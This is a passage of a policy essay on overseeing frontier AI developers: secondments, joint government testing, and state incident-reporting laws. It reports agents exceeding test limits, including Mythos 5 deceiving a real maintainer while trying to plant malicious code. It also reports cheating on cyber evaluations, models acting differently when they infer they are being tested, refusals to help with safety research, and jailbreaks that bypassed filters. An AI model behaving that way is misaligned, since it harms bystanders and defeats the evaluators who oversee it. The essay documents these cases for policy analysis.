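A secondee who expects to return to a developer has a reason to treat it leniently. American law deals with this mainly through recusal, which works well when the conflict is obvious, as when a secondee would be testing their employer's new model. It works less well for general rules. If a secondee helps decide how dangerous a jailbreak must be before a company has to report it, the decision affects their employer along with other developers, and removing everyone with a conflict could leave nobody who understands the question.

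O'Brien and colleagues think the danger is smaller in an emergency, because experts would serve briefly and do technical tasks instead of making policy. That may be too optimistic. The June dispute over Fable was about whether one jailbreak was serious, and that technical judgement decided whether a company could sell its best product. Their suggested safeguards are more convincing. If Congress opened the IPA to companies, it could ban company secondees from rule-making and require agencies to report each use of the scheme.

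A posting can also give one company privileged access. Its employee learns how the government tests models and which officials matter, and takes that knowledge back to the company even if confidentiality rules protect the documents. Taking people from several developers would spread the advantage, though smaller companies and universities find it harder to spare staff. An agency could also publish its general testing methods, which would leave secondees with less inside knowledge.

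Outside funding raises a similar worry about fellows. In 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society. It also reported on fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Fellowship organisers generally say that donors don't choose fellows or direct their work. But a fellow may still hesitate to recommend something a donor would oppose, particularly when looking for their next job.

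The cheapest safeguard is to disclose who pays for the advice, so that colleagues can discount it if necessary. Public money would be better, but Congress would have to provide it, and without donors some offices might have no technical adviser. A fund with many donors and independent selection of advisers is a reasonable compromise.

Finally, officials sometimes leave government for AI developers. Ball left the White House in August 2025, after its AI Action Plan came out, and said nobody had pushed him out, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. He has since joined OpenAI, though he says he keeps an independent public voice (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). A developer that employs former officials may understand a government's requests better, but may also know more about how to resist them.

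Cooling-off periods restrict what people can do after they leave government. In Britain, the government can delay or limit senior officials' new jobs for up to two years. But secondees are supposed to go back to their employers, so a ban on returning would end the scheme, and a narrower ban makes more sense. US law permanently forbids former officials to represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on substantially. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology goes further and warns its staff that they may have to stay off such a matter entirely when they return, so an AI researcher could have to give up their main project.

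Some people leave government only because their jobs were temporary. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill by Representative James Walkinshaw that would make it easier for technology fellows to stay. This would preserve more knowledge than a cooling-off period, because someone barred from joining a company can still leave government.

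### Have earlier schemes worked?

There is little direct evidence that secondments improve decisions about AI. The Tech Force is too new to judge, since its first members are still serving their terms. Official reviews of older schemes have often concentrated on procedure. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's inspector general examined the agency's use of unpaid experts, whose number had grown from two to nine, and found no documented process for recruiting them. That is a good reason to worry about favouritism, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the experts' advice.

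Evidence from other parts of government is mixed on whether officials favour their future employers. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had on the whole been tougher enforcers if they later moved to private law firms, perhaps to show their skill. Neither study covered secondments, where the next employer is known from the start. The patent result seems the more relevant warning, because an examiner, like a model tester, makes decisions about particular companies.

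The personnel office could produce better evidence fairly easily, because it recruits for the whole Tech Force. It could record how long each fellow waited for a clearance, which work they had to avoid and where they went next. It could also ask host agencies which decisions a fellow changed, and compare teams that got a fellow with similar teams that didn't.

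## How does joint evaluation work, and what has it achieved?

In a joint evaluation, a government body or outside group tests a developer's model with the developer's cooperation. Seconded experts can help officials understand evidence, but they can't give officials access to their employer's unreleased model. Joint evaluations have led to more documented fixes than advisory bodies or secondments have, but the developer can refuse requests at almost every step.

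### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in two months and a government institute wants to test it first. The steps described here combine the practices of UK AISI, CAISI and METR, a non-profit testing group, because few testing agreements are public and their terms differ.

| Step | What happens | Who can refuse what |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The two sides settle confidentiality, timing and the purpose of the tests | Either can decline to sign |
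| Access | The developer connects the testers to one or more versions of the model | The developer can withhold a version, internal records or extra time |
| Secure handling | A small group of testers works on protected computers | The developer can keep the model's weights, and a government can keep its test questions secret |
| Choice of tests | The testers pick the dangers, the tools and the number of attempts | The developer can withhold access that a particular test needs |
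| Results | The testers send their findings, and the developer looks for mistakes | A government can hold back anything that draws on secret intelligence |
| Fixes | The developer changes the model or its safeguards | The developer can decline |
| Retest | The testers attack the new version | The developer can release the model without waiting for them |
| Publication | Each side publishes its own account | The developer may have a right to remove secrets or veto an outside group's report, and a government can publish nothing |

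Testers usually want the model without its safeguards as well as the version customers will get. UK AISI can switch off developers' cybersecurity filters because it is a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* on an accident in July 2026.

Security measures protect the government's secrets as well as the company's. If a developer saw the test questions in advance, it could train the model to refuse those and little else. The testers also have to protect outsiders, because a model that can attack a simulated network might attack a real one.

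Besides writing questions, testers decide how many attempts the model gets and how long each can last. Allowing too few attempts or too little time can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers also have to read the record of what the model did, because a good score doesn't prove that the model has the skill in question if it could have cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

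The developer needs enough detail to reproduce a flaw, but the public version of the findings should leave that detail out. A retest should include more than the original attack, since the developer may have blocked only that one example.

### How testers gained access

UK AISI had to ask companies for access to their models before it could show how it would use that access. At Bletchley in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models, and by early February 2024 UK AISI had begun testing some of them before release. But the Financial Times reported that month that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if they revealed a danger. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still hadn't let the institute test models before release, and that Google DeepMind had given it only partial access. Jack Clark, a co-founder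 of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do.

Two months later, Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The institute had no new legal power, but it had become a more useful partner. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had published its first results on leading models. It had also agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access, which gave companies a chance to satisfy two governments with one evaluation.

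CAISI signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which provided for access to major new models before and after release. The two governments then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before each launched, but published the results four weeks after Anthropic's release and about two weeks after OpenAI's. The developers could use the findings before launch, while customers and outside researchers had to wait for publication.

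By May 2026, CAISI also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and tests of safeguards. Within about two years, testing before release had gone from a disputed favour to a normal part of launching a frontier model, at least for these companies.

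### Flaws that government testers helped to fix

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they had learned from the British and American testers. CAISI had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and found two new security flaws. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI found a way past those protections. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

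UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI helped the testers find weaknesses faster by giving them versions of its models without safeguards and letting them read the reasoning of its automated safety monitors.

Anthropic gave the two institutes early versions of the filters that screen its models' conversations. The institutes found several ways to bypass them, including a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that a patch wouldn't be enough and restructured part of the safeguard system.

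The companies chose what to report, so flaws they decided not to fix may be missing from these accounts. But the ChatGPT Agent case is good evidence that outsiders helped, because the company's own engineers had misjudged the danger. It is harder to say how often this happens, because the institutes don't publish a list of the flaws they report or the share that developers fix.

### What UK AISI can see by comparing models

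A company can't easily test its rivals' unreleased models, and customers would have reason to distrust its comparisons if it did. A public institute with access to several developers' models can track progress across the field. For example, UK AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone in its tests has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish.

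The institute also measured how long it takes for similar abilities to appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 it estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can use the current gap to estimate how long they have to fix public systems after a dangerous ability first appears in a model protected by a company's safeguards.

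Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend, have given less clear results. UK AISI tested three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. When the institute later had four models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, it confirmed no case of a model sabotaging safety research, but two of them often refused to help with that research, which is also a problem for a company that relies on them. In September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Newer models can improve in one respect and get worse in another, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

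### The executive order of June 2026

CAISI's agreements cover several kinds of danger, but Executive Order 14409 concentrates on hacking and puts different agencies in charge. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted on the design of the process, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

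The order also told the agencies to design a framework under which a developer can do three things:

- Ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
- Give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model.
- Work with the government to choose those partners, such as operators of power or water systems.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish this work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The framework they produced remains unpublished.

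The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) emphasised that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on a model, not a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA is well placed to judge what a skilled attacker could do with a model. However, it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may value the same abilities it is supposed to worry about. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that because the process is classified, the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the officials decide when that is.

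Taking part is voluntary. A developer doesn't have to ask for a decision on its model, offer access, wait the full 30 days or fix anything the government finds. The order authorises no compulsory licensing, but officials can still use powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

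Some lawyers anticipated that developers would feel pressure to take part in the reviews. Ropes & Gray called the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If enough companies follow that advice, a developer that skips the review would have to explain to a court or a congressional committee after an accident why it refused a test that its competitors had accepted.

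Later events support the lawyers. Within weeks of the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied.

### Are 30 days enough?

Tokens cost money and take time to generate, so testers limit how many an AI agent can use in each attempt. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that when this limit is raised, models solve harder tasks and the field appears to advance at a different speed. Tests with a low limit therefore understate what an attacker with more money could do.

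UK AISI had already seen this with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt at each simulated attack, and performance was still improving at that limit. The model also failed to complete a simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result didn't show whether it could attack the equipment.

These findings make a 30-day review harder to plan. Suppose an agent takes two days to use 100 million tokens, at $10 per million. The testers need five days to set up and another five to read the records and write their report, which leaves 20 days for the tests. They can run ten attempts at once, but they can't split up a single attempt, because each step depends on the one before.

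| Limit per attempt (invented timings) | Length of an attempt | Rounds of tests that fit | Cost of one round of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 2 days | 10 | $10,000 |
| 500 million tokens | 10 days | 2 | $50,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | 20 days | 1 | $100,000 |
| 2 billion tokens | 40 days | None | $200,000 |

Testers can run a billion-token test only once, so they can't start again if they make a mistake in the set-up, or retest the developer's fix at the same length if they find a flaw. Money is less of a constraint for a single test, but $100,000 is 1 percent of CAISI's annual budget, and a full evaluation needs many tests.

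Testers can get around some of this by running many short attempts and a few long ones, then reporting whether performance was still rising when the time ran out. A result such as "not completed within 500 million tokens, and still improving" would be much more useful to an official than "failed". The 30 days also end when trusted partners get the model, so the government may have longer if the developer then waits before releasing it to the public.

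The limit could matter even before the 30 days begin. If the NSA's classified test gives a model too few tokens, the model may fall below the threshold, and the government won't get the longer look that would have shown the mistake.

### When a test caused the incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. During a routine cybersecurity exercise, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

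They then went through all 122 runs of the exercise, which had involved seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery. By then it had told GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and had contacted others affected. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR.

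UK AISI acknowledged its own part. It had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet, with the developers' cyber filters off, and hadn't told them to leave real people alone. Some of its instructions wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The institute said it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner, as models became more capable. But bad instructions couldn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

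The institute had a reason to blame Anthropic's model, and Anthropic had a reason to blame the institute's set-up. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic did emphasise the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. It also promised its own investigation.

The two organisations analysed the model's behaviour separately and published on the same day, 23 October. For the institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly,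 though less often.

AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was real and unconnected to the test didn't make it attack less. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model might behave well only when it infers that it is being tested.

Anthropic didn't use the institute's mistakes to excuse its model's conduct, which it called "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The separate investigations made both accounts more credible, because either organisation could have contradicted the other.

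The incident also gives developers a legitimate reason to hesitate before giving testers a model with its filters off. A mistake by the testers can harm strangers, and newspapers will name the developer in their headlines. UK AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring. A developer could reasonably ask for such precautions in its agreement, as long as it doesn't use them to rule out realistic tests.

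### Evidence that the public couldn't see

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It gave METR an internal version with examples left out of the public one. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

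After seeing the withheld examples, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report alone would therefore have given readers too favourable a view, which METR's review could correct without disclosing the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. But Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their review as fairly lightweight, relied entirely on the internal report. They couldn't check whether the report's examples were typical, because Anthropic had chosen them.

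METR had much closer access in its next assessment, which looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or three times wouldn't be surprising.

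Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but the terms were better than in the earlier review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could say whether Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers still can't check the hidden data, but they know which conclusions rest on it. METR also accepted that the catastrophic risk was low but publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own early warning threshold, which METR thought its models had plausibly crossed.

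Anthropic has fair reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, since it may contain trade secrets or help malicious people. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives evaluators deep access so that they can publish reasoned conclusions in place of the evidence.

Letting one evaluator see the evidence and share only a verdict works best when experts agree on how to reach a conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that they don't yet. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If other researchers see only the verdict, they can't improve the methods or notice the evaluator's mistakes. Cotra's argument is strongest for examples of models misbehaving, which other researchers could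 learn a lot from. It is weaker for a company's computing budget, where a rough range would probably be enough.

### Depending on the company's goodwill

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The release came a month after the institute published its embarrassing findings about Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating. The company had limited the new model to American organisations and was working with the US government on wider access. After the export controls in June, it may have been unable or unwilling to send the model abroad. The British government said the institute was still collaborating with Anthropic.

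UK AISI's access can depend on the US government's goodwill as well as the developer's. A British minister who relies on the institute's warnings could therefore lose them because of a dispute between the developer and the US government.

METR's position is no stronger. According to Anthropic, METR's agreement to investigate three earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models gave it wide access and let employees share confidential information, but the agreement ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides agreed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR also discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. Similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

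Gyges is right that METR can't act like a bank regulator. But the article predates METR's most critical findings about Anthropic, which show that an evaluator without formal power can still contradict the company it evaluates. An earlier review led to changes in a company document. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research didn't support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. The greater danger may be that evaluators avoid asking for some things because they want the company to invite them back, which outsiders can't see in a published review.

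An evaluator that works with several companies depends less on any one of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents inside their own operations. If one of them refuses next time, METR can still work with the others, and the missing company's absence will be obvious. Public attention gives UK AISI similar leverage. Because the institute normally publishes its work, the press noticed within about a week that a test of Mythos 5.1 was missing. CAISI has had less of this protection since its public reports stopped, because few people would know if a company stopped cooperating.

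### When a pass becomes an endorsement

A developer can also use a narrow test as advertising. If an institute finds that a model didn't complete a simulated attack in ten attempts, the company can truthfully announce that government experts tested the model before release, and many customers will assume that the experts approved it. A developer could use METR's October review the same way, since "METR agrees that the risk is low" is accurate but leaves out the reason.

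Testers could insist on an agreement that, if the company mentions a test in public, lets them publish what they tested, how much computing power they used and what they didn't examine. Such a rule would have helped after the June dispute over Fable 5, when Anthropic quoted CAISI's praise for its safeguards but CAISI published no assessment of its own. An honest company would lose very little by accepting this condition, but a government that wants to keep its tests secret may be less keen.

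The temptation to settle for a weak audit will probably grow. The six companies that signed September's joint commitment with the White House have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company that has to announce an auditor within weeks has little time to negotiate deep access. If it also chooses and pays the auditor, it has a strong incentive to pick a lenient one.

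### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would break that link between the company and its assessor by accrediting evaluators and funding their work. (It is separate from the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.) Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing their next contract if they published an unwelcome finding.

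The details would determine how independent this made the evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund, for example, while the clearinghouse decided which evaluator examined which company. It could also rotate evaluators so that none became too attached to one developer, although each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems. If developers could withdraw their money at any time, evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole instead of on one company. Public money would avoid that, but CAISI's uncertain funding shows that it isn't always reliable either.

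Accreditation would be harder. Cotra's point about unsettled methods applies here too, because a clearinghouse that required particular tests could make everyone use the same inadequate ones. For now it would do better to accredit evaluators' conduct, for example by requiring them to hold no shares in developers, disclose personal ties, state the limits of each test and report every redaction that affected a conclusion. METR already does some of this voluntarily.

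A clearinghouse might also struggle to find enough people, because the same specialists could work for developers, UK AISI or METR. A strict ban on social ties would exclude many of those who know most. Requiring people to disclose friendships, while firmly banning shares and recent employment, would probably work better.

Even a well-funded clearinghouse, which could send a better evaluator than the developer would have chosen, couldn't get that evaluator access to the developer's systems if the developer refused and had no legal duty to cooperate.

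## Would legal duties or protections make companies more open?

A developer that can refuse an evaluator can also keep its failures private, unless a law gives it a reason to disclose them. A reporting duty requires every frontier developer to disclose certain facts, so a candid company is no longer the only one disclosing them. A protection limits how others may use the disclosed facts. American states have so far passed reporting duties with few protections for companies, and California's duty didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

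### The disclosure calculation under new rules

In the earlier invented example, a company gained $10 million by telling a government about a problem but risked a $100 million penalty. Staying silent risked a $150 million loss if the fact emerged. The new version makes two changes:

- A duty adds a $1 million fine for silence, the most that California can impose for one violation.
- A protection halves the chance of a penalty after telling. It doesn't remove the risk, because one government's promise rarely binds the others.

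If a company has a problem that no outsider knows about yet and expects its rivals to report, it faces a lower chance of a penalty and a higher chance of exposure.

| Rule (invented numbers) | What rivals do | Chance of a penalty after telling | Expected cost of telling | Chance the fact emerges anyway | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stay silent | 60% | $50 million | 10% | $15 million | Silence |
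| Protection only | Stay silent | 30% | $20 million | 10% | $15 million | Silence |
| Duty only | Ignore it | 60% | $50 million | 10% | $15.1 million | Silence |
| Duty only | Obey it | 30% | $20 million | 40% | $60.4 million | Telling |
| Both | Ignore the duty | 30% | $20 million | 10% | $15.1 million | Silence |
| Both | Obey the duty | 15% | $5 million | 40% | $60.4 million | Telling |

A 10 percent chance of paying a $1 million fine costs a company only $100,000 on average, so the fine itself hardly matters. The duty to disclose works when companies expect each other to obey it. If they don't, the fine would have to exceed $350 million for disclosing to cost less than staying silent. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be enough for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which could owe $600 million.

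Adding a protection makes the duty much easier to enforce. The fine would then need to exceed only $50 million. The government could instead keep the $1 million fine and raise the chance of exposure from 10 to 15 percent, perhaps by protecting employees who speak up.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has its own reporting duty.

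| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
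| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois law also requires large developers to have independent audits, which could check whether they are reporting what they should.

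The state laws apply to "critical safety incidents", a narrow category. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must report a loss of control over a model or the theft of a model's weights only if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

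OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days, though as far as anyone knows, nobody was injured. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, and its code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so EU rules might cover more cases like this, if the AI Act applies to models in testing at all.

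Even when a developer must report an incident, officials may learn little from the report. The text of SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four things. A developer could probably comply in a paragraph, without saying how often the model misbehaved, what the testers had told it to do or whether the fix worked.

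Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but need the state office's agreement to do so in New York. The summaries could reveal dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, although a summary of a company's own assessment is hard to check.

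In August 2026 OpenAI asked California for a broader law that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That requirement could hurt smaller rivals, which can't afford monitoring as easily. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

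### Secrecy without immunity

Neither state lets the public request incident reports. Cal OES can pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) reported that lawmakers might receive redacted versions.

An exemption from public-records law helps a company that fears its competitors, but not one that fears a lawsuit. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who enforces the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The exemption also doesn't normally stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. The states have imposed a duty on companies, backed by a small fine, and given them very little protection.

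### Has anyone filed a report, and who would read it?

There was no public count of SB 53 reports by 6 December 2026. Cal OES must send its first anonymised summary to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and New York's first annual report isn't due until 2028. If California's summary lists no incidents, that could mean that none qualified or that companies failed to report some. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check, and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

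Anonymity will also give developers little protection. Readers who learn from the summary that one developer's model deceived its monitors will have only a handful of companies to guess from.

New York announced the first full-time employee of its AI office in September 2026, three months before the duty begins. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general created a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Large developers have to pay a share of the office's costs, so its budget should be more secure than CAISI's.

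Cal OES is much bigger, with 1,914 positions in the 2026–27 budget, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. But it also handles earthquakes, emergency communications and billions of dollars in grants, so its size is little indication of whether it can judge an AI incident. It has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who came from the University of Oxford and helped write a guide to implementing SB 53. That guide, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), says California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to decide how to sort urgent reports from the rest.

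Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could share the work through a platform that financial regulators already have for exchanging confidential documents. All of this could prove temporary, though, because a December 2025 order by President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG (2026) warns that the frontier AI laws may be among its targets.

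### Employees who speak up

Whistleblower rules protect people who report problems, which makes it riskier for a company to stay silent. An employee may also know that a legally required report left out the worst part, and these rules make it safer to say so.

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees, according to the National Law Review. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies. SB 53's protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely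 on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and much risky behaviour in AI development is legal.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This omission matters less because New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The state's attorney general also runs a portal for tech workers. In the EU, whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and they extend to contractors and former staff.

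Private agreements can still discourage people from speaking out. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice. A clear law would at least let an employee's lawyer tell them which parts of such an agreement a court would not enforce.

### Protecting what companies share

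The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main American model for protecting companies themselves. It lets them exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking competition law and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. Regulators generally can't use what companies submit to punish otherwise lawful activity.

Some AI safety information probably qualifies already. The law covers methods of defeating a security control, and many jailbreaks fit that description. It is less clear whether the law covers a finding that models learn to deceive their trainers. Congress could extend it to such findings without letting companies fix prices or agree to hold back products. In September 2026, executives of several AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown, but an agreement to slow down would need a much broader exemption.

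An information-sharing centre could handle the exchange. Banks have had one since 1999. Members send in warnings, analysts remove the names and pass on the lessons, and officials can add their own intelligence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a similar centre for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI. That centre would cover more than the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws.

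More than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere ranked possible improvements to AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They placed better sharing of information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's researchers work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations, although better information sharing would help those companies less directly than more testing and audits would.

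AI developers tried a private version in 2025, when members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This lets rivals warn each other quickly, but governments and independent researchers learn only what the members choose to pass on. A public centre could reserve some places for researchers, at least when it discusses incidents that companies have already fixed.

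Dean Ball proposes a much larger protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies. Developers that met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball also expects these bodies to help companies share safety research without breaching competition law. The protection gives companies a strong reason to join, but they would earn it by meeting a standard and might still tell the government very little. It also wouldn't cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where no customer was involved.

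### How pilots came to report their mistakes

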